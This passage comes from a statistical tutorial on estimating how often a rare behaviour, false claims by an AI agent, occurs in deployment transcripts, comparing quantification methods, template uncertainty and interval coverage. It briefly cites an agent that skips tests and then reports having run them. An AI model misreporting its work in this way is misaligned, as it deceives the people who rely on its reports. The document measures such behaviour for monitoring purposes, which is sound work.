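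In the example, the analyst starts at π = q, where the correction does nothing, so the first pass gives the same 2.7% as before. Putting this lower prevalence in the formula reduces the probability that a run in bin 3 is positive from 77% to 49%, and the second pass gives 1.4%. The next three passes give 0.90%, 0.71% and 0.62%. The tenth gives 0.51%, and the estimate settles at 0.5%.

EM and the binned fit agree because both fit the mixture model; Tasche describes the EM result as the maximum-likelihood estimate of π in that model. EM does not require bins or explicit templates, because the formula uses only the ratio p1/p0 for each transcript, which can be calculated from the classifier's probabilities as c/(1 − c) × (1 − q)/q.

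However, EM needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the classifier in the example reports 95% for runs in bin 4, where the correct figure for the proxy data is 98%, and is right about the other bins. EM then estimates 0.21% instead of 0.5%. If the classifier reports 90%, the estimate falls to zero. An error of a few points near 100% is easy to overlook, but it changes the ratio p1/p0 from 500 to 190 or 90, and almost all the information about a rare behaviour comes from runs with scores in this range. A binned template fit avoids the problem by measuring the ratio on proxy data, so its scores need not be probabilities.

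Tasche also shows that the EM estimate ends at zero if the average of p1/p0 over the deployment transcripts is 1 or less. In similar circumstances the adjusted count would usually be negative. EM, like any fit that restricts π to between 0 and 1, therefore clips its estimates, which biases their average upward. An analyst can avoid this bias in a binned fit by letting π go slightly below zero, as long as the expected count in every bin stays positive.

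Tasche also showed that the likelihood methods have an advantage over the adjusted count. In large samples, EM gives the right rate even if the distribution of scores within each class changes, as long as the ratio p1/p0 at each score stays the same. Suppose the shares of deployment negatives in the four bins are 0.926, 0.067, 0.006 and 0.001 instead of those in the template, and the shares of positives are 0.049, 0.251, 0.200 and 0.500. Both classes now have fewer runs in bin 3 and more in bin 2, but the ratio in each bin is unchanged. The likelihood fit with the old templates still gives 0.5%, while the adjusted count with bins 3 and 4 flagged gives 0.06%. Developers should not rely on this protection, because a real difference between proxy and deployment data may not preserve the ratios.

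### Smooth templates

A histogram can put two nearly equal scores in different bins. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bell curve on each labelled example and averaging the curves into a smooth template. Alejandro Moreo and colleagues used this idea to build the quantifier KDEy in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024). Some versions of KDEy minimise a distance, and one maximises the likelihood.

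The benefit is greatest when there are many classes. A classifier then gives each item a list of probabilities, and histogram methods make a separate histogram for each class. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that KDEy instead places its bell curves on the complete lists, which preserves information about which probabilities tend to be high together. With only two classes, one probability determines the other, so there is no such information to preserve. In experiments by Moreo and colleagues, KDEy beat the earlier histogram methods on problems with many classes and was competitive on problems with two.

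The analyst must choose the width of the bell curves, known as the bandwidth. When the behaviour is rare, the estimate is sensitive to this choice. Only one proxy negative in a thousand reaches bin 4, so a bandwidth that spreads another 0.1% of the negatives' template into that bin would double the expected number of false alarms there. The fit would then attribute too few of the high-scoring runs to positives.

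### How the methods compare

Schumacher and colleagues ran the widest comparison, on 40 public data sets that ranged from spam emails to loan defaults. For problems with two classes they varied the share of positives in the training data from 5% to 90% and in the test data from 0% to 90%, and drew ten samples for each combination. Most methods used the same simple classifier, a logistic regression. The table gives the average absolute error in π for a selection of methods. (The paper adds up the errors for positives and negatives, which are equal, so the figures here are half of those it prints.)

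| Method | How it works | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman's method | Corrected count, with the threshold at the training prevalence | 5.1 |
| Median sweep | Median of corrected counts over many thresholds | 5.3 |
| Corrected average probability | Average probability, adjusted with proxy averages | 5.4 |
| DyS | Ten bins, Topsøe distance | 5.7 |
| Max | Corrected count at the threshold with the widest gap | 5.9 |
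| EM | Repeated correction of probabilities | 6.7 |
| Forman's mixture model | 100 bins, sum of absolute differences | 11.2 |
| Adjusted count | Corrected count at the default threshold | 13.9 |
| Raw count | No correction | 26.5 |

Four of the five best methods are corrected counts or averages, and the fifth, DyS, fits a whole histogram. This matches the running example, where choosing a good threshold gave most of the benefit of the fit. The adjusted count did poorly mainly at its default threshold. Schumacher and colleagues say Max and median sweep succeed because they keep TPR − FPR large.

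The ranking of the methods depends on the error measure. Schumacher and colleagues also used a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes estimates that give the rarer class too small a share, and DyS was then best on more data sets than any other method. Max, median sweep and DyS had the three best average ranks on both measures, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. DyS did somewhat worse than median sweep when there was little training data.

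Schumacher and colleagues found that HDy had an average error of 11.2 points, but they applied the Hellinger distance to the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts, so their version had only two bins. Its results are almost identical to those of a corrected count from the same verdicts, and they provide little evidence about how well matching histograms of scores works.

Tasche proposes that an estimator should at least give the right answer when it has unlimited data and only the prevalence has changed, a property called Fisher consistency. He proves that the adjusted count and EM have this property and gives a counterexample showing that CDE-Iterate, a method that repeatedly adjusts a classifier and counts its verdicts, does not. CDE-Iterate also did poorly in the tests by Schumacher and colleagues, with an average error of 23 points, not much better than the raw count.

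None of these figures shows how well a method would measure a rate of 0.5%. Only two of the twelve test prevalences were below 5%, and many of the data sets had a few thousand examples or fewer. Even on the largest, with about 130,000 records from a particle-physics experiment, DyS and median sweep had average errors of 0.3 percentage points. That error is small when the prevalence is 40%, but it is more than half of the 0.5% rate the developer wants to measure.

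The LeQua competitions tested the methods on text. *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, describes the first one, which used Amazon product reviews. In the two-class task, teams received 5,000 labelled reviews and estimated the share of favourable ones in each of 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews. In another task, they received 20,000 labelled reviews and estimated the shares of 28 product categories in test samples of 1,000 reviews. The organisers chose each test sample's prevalence at random, with every possible value equally likely.

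They ranked the teams by relative absolute error, which divides the error for each class by that class's true share and averages over the classes. An estimate of 1% when the truth is 0.5% scores about 50%, before a small smoothing adjustment, while an estimate of 50.5% when the truth is 50% scores 1%. This is more useful for rare behaviours than absolute error, which is the same in both cases. But the test prevalences were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about one two-class sample in a hundred had fewer than 1% favourable reviews, which is at most two of its 250 reviews.

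A version of EM won the 28-category task in which teams received the reviews already converted to lists of numbers. Senz and Bunse, in *DortmundAI at LeQua 2022*, had added a term to EM that discourages extreme estimates, but their later experiments showed that the win came mainly from extensive tuning of the method's settings. KDEy later did better on the same task.

LeQua 2024 had four tasks, again with product reviews. Lotz and Bunse, in *Lamarr at LeQua2024*, entered all four with a method that directly maximises the same likelihood function that EM increases step by step. They came third in the two-class task with label shift, second in the tasks with 28 categories and with ordered classes, and first in the two-class task with covariate shift. They left out kernel densities, which had brought no improvement in early experiments.

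These results make maximum likelihood a sound default, but they do not show that it beats a corrected count with a good threshold when there are only two classes. For a rare behaviour, how one handles the highest scores probably matters more than which of the better methods one chooses.

### Choosing the bins and the classifier

Bins are useful where the proportion of positives changes quickly with the score. In the example, merging bins 1 and 2 leaves the standard error at 0.035 points, because the items in both are almost all negatives. Merging bins 3 and 4 raises it to 0.047, because their proportions of positives differ greatly.

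Some common default ways of choosing bins therefore work badly for rare behaviours. If the developer made ten bins with equal numbers of deployment runs, the top bin would hold 10,000 runs. It would combine bins 2, 3 and 4 with thousands of runs from bin 1, and the standard error would roughly triple, to about 0.11 points. Bins of equal width can fail in the same way if the scores cluster near 0 and 1. It is better to use the proxy data to choose the bin edges, with narrow bins at the top and one wide bin for the many low scores.

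Bins can also be too narrow to hold enough proxy transcripts. In the example, only 10 proxy negatives reach bin 4, and splitting it in two would leave about five in each half. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that too many bins explain why Forman's mixture model, with 100 bins, had twice the error of DyS, with ten. The two methods also use different distances, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of bins. Schumacher and colleagues also think that rounding scores to two decimals may have caused median sweep to fail badly on one data set where the classifier gave extreme scores.

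The ideal score for a template fit is the ratio p1/p0, or any score that ranks transcripts in the same order. A better classifier separates positives from negatives more clearly, which makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a limit. If the developer treats the month as a sample from a longer period, even a perfect classifier would leave a standard error of 0.022 points in the example, because the number of false claims would vary by chance from month to month.

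Within that limit, moving every negative in bin 4 down to bin 3 would reduce the standard error from 0.035 to 0.030 points. Moving every positive in bin 3 up to bin 4 instead would reduce it to 0.028. Once most of the top bin is positive, finding more positives can help more than removing the remaining false alarms.

Ordinary tuning for accuracy may achieve neither. Schumacher and colleagues repeated their two-class tests with tuned classifiers on the 24 smaller data sets. Tuning clearly improved the raw count, but the best methods, including DyS and median sweep, seemed to do slightly worse. A classifier's overall accuracy depends mostly on the common cases near its decision threshold, while the precision of a prevalence estimate can depend on a small number of cases far above it. A developer choosing between classifiers can instead compare the standard errors they would give at a plausible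 prevalence.

The templates for any classifier should come from transcripts that it did not see in training. A classifier tends to separate its own training examples too well, so templates made from them would have too many positives and too few negatives in the top bin. Schumacher and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into ten parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. For one of the baseline methods at LeQua 2022, Esuli and colleagues instead set aside 40% of the labelled reviews to measure the classifier's error rates. When there are only 1,000 proxy positives, as in the example, cross-validation has the advantage of using every one both to train the classifier and to fill a template.

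## Error bars when the templates are themselves samples

The template fit's standard error of 0.035 percentage points is calculated as if the developer knew exactly how positives and negatives score. But the developer estimates the templates from 10,000 proxy negatives and 1,000 proxy positives, and another sample of either would give slightly different templates. Allowing for this more than doubles the fit's standard error, to 0.076 points, and nearly triples the adjusted count's.

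### Three sources of random error

The adjusted count combines the flag rate from deployment, the FPR from the proxy negatives and the TPR from the proxy positives, each measured on a separate sample. The delta method gives the resulting error. For each rate, it multiplies the standard error by the slope of the estimate, meaning how much the estimate changes per small change in that rate, and squares the result. Because the samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the three squares.

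The slopes come from the formula π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). A small rise in the flag rate raises the estimate by 1 / (TPR − FPR) times as much. A small rise in the FPR lowers it by (1 − π) / (TPR − FPR) times as much, and a small rise in the TPR by π / (TPR − FPR) times as much. A rate r measured on n transcripts has variance r(1 − r)/n. Writing F for the flag rate, and N, N0 and N1 for the numbers of deployment runs, proxy negatives and proxy positives, the variance of the estimate is

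[F(1 − F)/N + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/N0 + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/N1] / (TPR − FPR)².

Lee and colleagues use the same formula for language-model judges. In the running example, with bins 3 and 4 flagged, it gives:

| Sample | Transcripts | Standard error it contributes, in points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment runs | 100,000 | 0.047 | 12% |
| Proxy negatives | 10,000 | 0.125 | 87% |
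| Proxy positives | 1,000 | 0.008 | under 1% |
| All three | | 0.134 | 100% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the proxy negatives, because their error applies to almost every run in deployment. The FPR has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is about 100 flags across 99,500 negatives. After correction, that shifts the estimate by about 125 positives. The TPR has a larger standard error of 1.3 points, but it applies to only 500 runs and shifts the estimate by about 8.

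More proxy negatives therefore help most. Ten times as many would cut the total error from 0.134 to 0.062 points. Ten times as many deployment runs would cut it only to 0.126, and ten times as many proxy positives would leave it at 0.134. Discarding nine tenths of the proxy positives would raise the error only to 0.136, although the smaller set might also represent fewer kinds of false claim. Someone has to check that the extra negatives are negative. If the developer used 10,000 unchecked deployment runs as negatives, about 50 of them would be positives, the measured FPR would equal the flag rate, and the estimate would be zero.

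The priorities reverse for common behaviours. At a prevalence of 50%, the proxy positives would contribute 0.80 percentage points of a total standard error of 0.83.

Lee and colleagues offer a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two classes, but it assumes a nearly perfect judge and uses the flag rate where the variance formula has the prevalence. In the example, it gives about 16 negatives for each positive, while minimising the variance directly gives about 50. The standard errors would be almost the same, at 0.132 and 0.131 points. A developer who finds positives much harder to find than negatives should use an even larger share of negatives.

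The deployment sample's share of the error depends on whether the developer wants the prevalence in the transcripts at hand or in the wider population they came from, a distinction Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) make in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*. The figure of 0.047 points is for the wider population. For this month's 100,000 runs alone, it would be 0.041 points, because the number of false claims in those runs is fixed and only the classifier's errors vary.

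The same reasoning applies to the template fit. The deployment sample contributes 0.035 points to the standard error, the proxy negatives 0.066 and the proxy positives 0.012, which combine in quadrature to 0.076. An adjusted count that flags only bin 4 has a standard error of 0.075, so uncertainty in the templates removes the fit's small advantage over a well-chosen threshold.

### When more deployment data stop helping

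With 10,000 proxy negatives, the adjusted count's standard error cannot fall below 0.126 points, however many deployment runs the developer scores. Once the deployment sample exceeds about 14,000 runs, it is the smaller source of error.

A similar limit appeared in a particle physics simulation. Ilgin (2026), in *Statistical validation of template-based parameter extraction*, tested methods for a proposed collider at CERN. The task was to estimate the share of simulated collisions that produced three sprays of particles rather than two. The true share was 0.30. Ilgin built nine templates of 5,000 events each, for shares from 0.10 to 0.50. One fit returned the share of the best-matching template, and another blended neighbouring templates so that it could return values in between.

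Over 10,000 repetitions, the blended fit was more accurate than the simpler fit with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 events, but less accurate with 2,000, where its typical error was 0.0160 against 0.0128. Ilgin attributes this to chance irregularities in the templates, which blending carries over into the estimate. The comparison favours the simpler fit, because one of its nine permitted answers was exactly right. But the blended fit's average error also grew, from 0.0027 at 200 events to 0.0058 at 2,000, which larger samples should not cause if the templates are exact. In a separate test of the simpler fit, increasing the size of each template from 1,000 to 20,000 events reduced the typical error from 0.0290 to 0.0162.

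When a developer uses the same proxy data for every monthly estimate, errors in the templates make all the estimates too high or too low together. Averaging twelve months therefore reduces the error from the deployment samples but not the 0.126-point standard error from the templates. The shared error nearly cancels when the developer subtracts one month's estimate from another's. In the example, the change between two months has a standard error of about 0.07 points, half that of either month's estimate. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that false reports have fallen while knowing only roughly how common they are.

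### Fitting the templates along with the prevalence

An ordinary template fit treats the templates as exact when comparing them with the deployment histogram. Particle physicists used to deal with this by simulating plenty of events. Barlow and Beeston (1993), in *Fitting using finite Monte Carlo samples*, mention a rule of thumb that simulated samples should be ten times larger than the real one. In their test at that ratio, fits that ignored template error performed about as well as fits that allowed for it. The developer in the example has only a tenth as many proxy negatives as deployment runs.

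Barlow and Beeston's solution treats the true content of every template bin as unknown. Let A0_b be the number of proxy negatives that bin b would hold on average over many draws, and a0_b the number it actually holds. A1_b and a1_b are the same for positives. The expected number of deployment runs in the bin is then

f_b = (1 − π) × (N/N0) × A0_b + π × (N/N1) × A1_b,

and the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

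Σ [n_b ln f_b − f_b] + Σ [a0_b ln A0_b − A0_b] + Σ [a1_b ln A1_b − A1_b],

where n_b is the number of deployment runs observed in the bin. The first sum rewards agreement with the deployment data, and the other two penalise template contents that stray from the proxy counts. The A values are nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that nobody wants for their own sake but that the analyst must estimate to get π. The example has eight of them, four for each template.

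Barlow and Beeston made this manageable for thousands of bins. For any trial value of π, the best template contents in a bin depend on a single number, t_b = 1 − n_b/f_b, which the analyst finds by solving one equation for that bin. Each content is then the observed proxy count divided by 1 + s × t_b, where s is the factor that multiplies that content in f_b. In the example, s is about 10 for negatives, because each proxy negative represents ten deployment runs, and 0.5 for positives. When the data and the templates disagree, the fit therefore adjusts the negatives' template proportionally more than the positives'.

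This matters a lot in the top bin, which holds only 10 proxy negatives, so its expected count is uncertain by about a third. Suppose the developer tries a prevalence of 0.25%. If the templates are treated as exact, the bin should hold about 225 deployment runs, but it holds 350, which puts its log-likelihood about 30 below the maximum. If the template can vary, the best fit at this prevalence has an expected count of about 21 proxy negatives, with only 10 appearing by chance. A count that low would occur less than 1% of the time, so 0.25% still fits poorly, but the bin's log-likelihood is now only about 4 below its maximum.

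Allowing the templates to vary makes the calculated standard error close to the real one. The ordinary fit would have given 0.035 points, when its real error is 0.076. The estimate hardly improves, as its real standard error falls only to 0.073 points.

The method also handles empty bins. A bin that holds three proxy negatives on average is empty in about 5% of draws, yet a rate of three in 10,000 would mean about 30 false alarms in deployment. If no proxy negative had reached bin 4, an ordinary fit would set the rate of negatives there to zero. Barlow and Beeston's fit allows an empty bin's true content to be above zero if the source's scale factor s is the largest, as the negatives' is here.

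### One parameter per bin

*Incorporating Nuisance Parameters in Likelihoods for Multisource Spectra* (Conway, 2011) describes a practical drawback of the full method. A computer solves the equation for each bin only approximately, so the computed likelihood has tiny jumps. Standard minimisation software estimates slopes and curvatures from small differences in the likelihood, so the jumps can lead it to wildly wrong values.

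Conway replaced the separate contents of each bin with one factor, β, which multiplies the bin's whole expected count μ. The best β is close to 1 unless the data pull it away, and a Gaussian penalty limits how far it can go. The bin contributes

n ln(βμ) − βμ − (β − 1)² / (2σ²)

to the log-likelihood, where σ is the relative uncertainty of μ that comes from the finite templates. The best β solves a quadratic equation, β² + (μσ² − 1)β − nσ² = 0, so the computer can find it exactly. According to *RooHammerModel* (2020), a paper on fitting software, HistFactory fits commonly use a one-parameter version of this kind, known as Barlow–Beeston lite.

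Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb (2022), in *A fast and stable approximate maximum-likelihood method for template fits*, derived Conway's formula from the exact likelihood and found that it rests on two approximations. One treats a single source as dominant in each bin, and the other replaces the Poisson distribution of the template counts with a Gaussian. They kept the single factor but restored the Poisson form. Their version converts the template's uncertainty into an effective count, μ_eff = 1/σ², and the best factor is simply

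β = (n + μ_eff) / (μ + μ_eff).

Templates built from many examples give a large μ_eff and keep β near 1. With very few examples, β moves to whatever value matches the data, so the bin provides almost no information about π.

For the top bin in the example, at the trial prevalence of 0.25%, the methods compare as follows:

| Treatment of the templates | Shortfall in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact | 29.8 |
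| Barlow and Beeston, full | 3.9 |
| Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb | 4.7 |
| Conway | 5.8 |

Any of the last three is far better than ignoring the problem, and the refined version is closer to the full one than Conway's is. With only ten proxy negatives in the bin, the Gaussian penalty understates how plausible a large upward correction is.

Dembinski and Abdelmotteleb compared the three methods on simulated data with 250 signal and 750 background events in 15 bins, repeating each test 2,000 times. With 10,000 simulated events per template, the three methods gave almost the same results. With 100 events and two strongly overlapping templates, all three gave biased estimates, and some estimates were wrong by more than five of their own standard errors. These large errors were least common with the full method, slightly more common with the new approximation, and most common with Conway's. For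 a problem with four bins, as in the example, the full method is fast enough to use, and the approximations save little time.

### Ways to make an interval

The bootstrap needs the least mathematics. As in the audit of authoritarian leanings, the developer must redraw every sample, here the deployment runs, the proxy negatives and the proxy positives. Igiraneza and colleagues do this 1,000 times and take the middle 90% of the results as a 90% interval. To compare two months, the developer should use the same redrawn proxy data for both, so that the shared error can cancel. The bootstrap still understates the uncertainty when a measured error rate is zero or a template bin is empty.

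Lee and colleagues base their interval on the variance formula but avoid this weakness by adding one imaginary flagged transcript and one imaginary unflagged transcript to each proxy class before calculating its error rate. If none of 1,000 proxy negatives were flagged, the formula would use an FPR of about 0.1% with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, instead of zero for both.

A profile likelihood gives an interval directly from the fit. For each trial value of π, the analyst finds the template contents that maximize the likelihood, then keeps every π whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum, which gives a 95% interval in large samples. With Barlow and Beeston's likelihood, the interval in the example runs from about 0.34% to 0.64%. It extends further below the 0.5% estimate than above it, because a bin that held 10 proxy negatives could more easily have a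 true content of 17 than of 3.

Bayesian methods average over the nuisance parameters instead of choosing their best values. Conway tried both on a variety of complex fits and found nearly identical results, although averaging took orders of magnitude more computing time. For a simple model this is no longer much of an obstacle. Igiraneza and colleagues' method, Precise Quantifier, puts a prior distribution on the prevalence and on the contents of both templates, then draws thousands of combinations that are compatible with all the data. Its priors are flat by default, which amounts to adding one imaginary transcript to every template bin. This has little effect in a bin with hundreds of transcripts, but in the example it would raise the proxy negatives in the top bin from 10 to 11 and lower the estimated prevalence by about 0.02 points.

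### Checking whether the intervals are wide enough

Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The true prevalence in real deployment data is unknown, so analysts check coverage with pseudo-experiments. They choose a true prevalence and true templates, then simulate all three samples and calculate the interval thousands of times, counting how often it contains the chosen prevalence. In the running example, the ordinary fit's nominal 95% intervals would contain the true prevalence only about 64% of the time.

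Lee and colleagues checked their intervals with the same simulated judge, using 100 calibration responses of each class. The 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage at every true rate they tried, while intervals that did not account for the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate. On real votes between chatbots, coverage for the six models was between 95% and 99%, but the intervals were wide, with average lengths from 18 to 27 percentage points.

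Igiraneza and colleagues measured the coverage of 90% intervals on simulated scores and on real data, including product reviews and HIV samples. Precise Quantifier usually gave the narrowest intervals without losing coverage, especially when the classifier was good and the labelled set was at least half the size of the unlabelled one. Expectation-maximisation with a bootstrap came second. Using eight bins instead of four narrowed the intervals, but using 16 or 32 sometimes reduced coverage.

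Their results are less informative about rare behaviours. They spread the true prevalence evenly from 0% to 100%, so intervals that failed badly below 1% would hardly change the average. They also recommend bins with equal numbers of labelled transcripts, which worked well when half the transcripts were positive. In the running example only 9% are positive, and using eight such bins would combine all of bins 3 and 4 with most of bin 2 in a single bin.

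Methods designed to account for template noise can also produce intervals that contain the true value too rarely. In *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples*, Alexe, Bendavid and colleagues (2024) simulated an experiment with two million events in 200 bins, and templates of about the same total size. The signal and background templates differed only in that background was 3% more common in half of the bins. Nominal 68.3% intervals contained the true signal 52% of the time when the fit ignored template noise, and only 44% to 45% of the time when it used the full Barlow–Beeston likelihood to account for that noise.

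The templates were built from millions of events, but each bin held only about 5,000. Chance alone made the two templates differ by about 2% in a typical bin, which is more than the real difference of 1.5% on either side of the average. A fit that ignored this noise treated chance differences as real, so the templates seemed easier to distinguish than they were. It reported an error of about 0.057, when even perfect templates would have given 0.094.

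Barlow–Beeston lite's 68% coverage looked correct, but it fell to 26% and 10% when Alexe and colleagues made the true signal about 47% stronger or weaker. Pseudo-experiments at a single setting can therefore be falsely reassuring, so a developer should test several values of π. Every method had correct coverage when the simulated samples were 40 times the size of the data, but ten times was not quite enough. Using fewer bins also helped.

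The problem also arose in a real analysis, the CMS collaboration's measurement of the W boson's mass at CERN. The measurement used about 100 million events in roughly 3,000 bins, and the simulations had about four times the statistical power of the data. The intervals were still somewhat too narrow, so the physicists had to inflate the template uncertainty. The running example is much easier because it has only four bins and two very different templates. A weak classifier with its score divided into many bins would be closer to the case that Alexe and colleagues studied.

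Pseudo-experiments of this kind check only random error. They draw the deployment scores from the same distributions as the proxy scores, so they cannot detect the systematic error that arises when the real distributions differ, and larger samples do not reduce that error.

### Estimates near zero

Intervals of "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" become unreliable when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose the developer has largely fixed the false claims, and the next month's adjusted count is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.132 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.16% to 0.36%, and cutting it off at zero gives a sensible answer. But if chance had produced an estimate of −0.3%, the whole interval would lie below zero, so cutting it off there would leave no interval to report.

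Reporting only an upper limit can still give a negative number. A one-sided 95% limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which is also negative for an estimate of −0.3%. Coverage can also be too low if the developer chooses between an upper limit and a two-sided interval after seeing the estimate, even though each has the right coverage when used consistently.

In 1998, the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed a method that solves both problems. For each trial prevalence, the analyst takes every possible estimate and divides its likelihood at that prevalence by its likelihood at the best-fitting permitted prevalence, which is zero if the estimate is negative. The analyst then accepts estimates in order of this ratio, highest first, until their total probability reaches 95%. The interval consists of every trial prevalence for which the analyst accepted the estimate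 actually obtained.

These are the results for the adjusted count, treating its errors as normal with a standard error of 0.132 points:

| Estimate | Symmetric 95% interval | Feldman–Cousins 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3% | −0.56% to −0.04% | 0% to 0.07% |
| 0% | −0.26% to 0.26% | 0% to 0.26% |
| 0.1% | −0.16% to 0.36% | 0% to 0.36% |
| 0.3% | 0.04% to 0.56% | 0.08% to 0.56% |

The method switches automatically from an upper limit to a two-sided interval at an estimate of about 0.22%, and its interval is never empty. However, its upper limit is oddly strict when the estimate is far below zero. A developer who obtained an estimate of −0.3% could claim a rate below 0.07%, although repeating the same measurement would typically give a limit of 0.26% if the behaviour were absent. Feldman and Cousins therefore advised experimenters in this position to report both the limit they obtained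 and the average limit they would expect if there were no signal. This seems a useful safeguard when an AI developer has an incentive to report low rates.

The original method also assumes that the analyst knows the templates. Alexe and colleagues tested a common extension, which simulates new data at each trial value using the template contents that best fit the data at that value. In their difficult example, its coverage was between 48% and 66%, still below the 68.3% target. Another version also varied the template contents at random within their uncertainty. Its coverage was between 68% and 85%, so its intervals were sometimes wider than necessary. For a claim that a behaviour is nearly absent, it is safer for intervals to be slightly too wide than too narrow.

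## How a mismatch biases the estimate

A mismatch occurs when transcripts of the same class have different score distributions in the proxy and deployment data. It can shift the average estimate away from the true prevalence, by an amount that depends on the estimator and on which scores differ.

### Two assumptions that compete

Any method that estimates prevalence without labelling deployment transcripts must assume that some property of existing labelled data also holds in deployment. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) sorts these methods by which property they assume is stable. Some assume that the score distribution within each class is the same in deployment as in the labelled data. Others assume a stable calibration curve, which means that a transcript with a given score is as likely to be positive in deployment as in the labelled data.

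When prevalence changes, these assumptions cannot both be true. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transcript with score s is positive are

c(s) / (1 − c(s)) = π / (1 − π) × p1(s) / p0(s),

where c(s) is the calibration curve and p1 and p0 are the templates for positives and negatives. If the templates stay the same, a change in π must move the curve. In the running example, positives and negatives stand at 1 to 10 in the proxy data and 1 to 199 in deployment, so the odds at every score are 19.9 times lower in deployment. In bin 3 they fall from 3.3 to 0.17, which is the drop from 77% to 14% described earlier. If the curve stays the same instead, the ratio p1/p0 must change to offset the new π, so at least one template must change. The exception, which González and colleagues illustrate, is a classifier that never gives a positive and a negative the same score. Its curve takes only the values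 0 and 1, and a change in prevalence leaves both the curve and the templates alone.

The adjusted count, the corrected average probability, median sweep and the template fits all need stable score distributions. Of these, the adjusted count needs the least, because only the TPR and FPR at its threshold have to stay the same. EM needs only the ratio p1/p0 to stay the same. The plain average of calibrated probabilities needs a stable calibration curve.

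We cannot tell from the deployment scores alone which assumption is right, because both can reproduce the histogram exactly. If the proxy templates hold in deployment, the example's 100,000 scores imply a prevalence of 0.5%. If the proxy calibration curve holds instead, they imply 2.7%, with about 18% of the positives in bin 1, 40% in bin 2, 29% in bin 3 and 12% in bin 4. The second assumption is not believable here, because the developer chose how many false claims to induce, and that choice shaped the curve. A stable curve is more plausible when the labels come from an earlier period of real use.

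Suppose the developer has labelled enough of this month's runs to know the true curve, which rises from 0.03% in bin 1 to 72% in bin 4. Next month the four bins hold 94,100, 4,110, 1,191 and 599 runs. A template fit gives a prevalence of 1.0%, double this month's rate, while averaging the curve's probabilities gives 0.70%. Wu and Resnick explain that assuming a stable curve dampens a change in the scores, while assuming stable score distributions amplifies it. An average of the curve's probabilities must also lie within the curve's range, so here it could never fall below 0.03%, even if the developer eliminated the behaviour.

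### What happens under the wrong assumption

Wu and Resnick connect each assumption to a causal story. Stable score distributions are natural when the label comes first and produces the text, as when a buyer who already likes a product writes a review recommending it. An agent that skips the tests and then writes a report claiming to have run them resembles this case. The other assumption goes with text that comes first and produces the label, as when readers decide whether that review is helpful, or when users may or may not find a response insulting. Real data can mix the two, and Wu and Resnick acknowledge that their framework gives limited guidance on choosing between them.

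They used simulations to show how choosing the wrong assumption biases the estimate. In each simulation, they generated a base dataset and a target dataset of 20,000 items, labelled up to 2,000 items from the base dataset, and estimated the prevalence in the target dataset under each assumption. They repeated the estimation 1,000 times. The table gives the average estimates.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True base rate | True target rate | Template fit | Calibrated average |
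|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20% | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20% | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23% | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31% | 33% | 98% | 33% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate averages when the assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 percentage points and the weak one by 36 to 65. In the last row, the true rate rose by about two percentage points, but the template fit estimated it at 98%. The weak classifier's templates overlap so much that only an extreme prevalence could account for the change in scores.

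A strong classifier protects less against bias from a mismatch when the behaviour is rare. In the running example, the classifier catches 80% of positives and flags 1% of negatives, yet the two assumptions led to estimates of 1.0% and 0.70% for the same month.

Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. They scored the comments with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Their overall estimates were 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 12.93% for YouTube. Switching between assuming stable score distributions and assuming a stable calibration curve changed the weekly estimates by much more than sampling error did, so reporting only one method's interval would have hidden most of the uncertainty. Towards the end of 2022,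 Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and more toxic under the second.

Perspective changed in May 2022 and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments. The template-fit estimates still dropped sharply at the changeover, while the calibrated averages hardly changed. A sudden, lasting drop in real toxicity that week was unlikely, so they took this as evidence for a stable curve. As a similar check, they suggest that other projects run two independent classifiers and prefer the assumption under which their estimates agree.

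This check favours the calibrated average. A worthless classifier has a flat calibration curve, so its calibrated average always equals the base rate in the reference data. Two such classifiers would agree perfectly however much the true prevalence had changed. Agreement is more informative if both classifiers separate the classes well.

### The bias of the adjusted count

For the adjusted count, the bias has an exact formula. The error in each rate is its deployment value minus its proxy value. The expected flag rate depends on the deployment rates, while the correction uses the proxy rates. Substituting the first into the second gives

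bias = [π × (TPR error) + (1 − π) × (FPR error)] / (proxy TPR − proxy FPR).

The table applies this to the running example, where the true prevalence is 0.5% and the proxy data give a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.010.

| Deployment TPR | Deployment FPR | Expected flags | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.010 | 1,395 | 0.50% |
| 0.80 | 0.013 | 1,694 | 0.88% |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 1,245 | 0.31% |
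| 0.50 | 0.013 | 1,544 | 0.69% |

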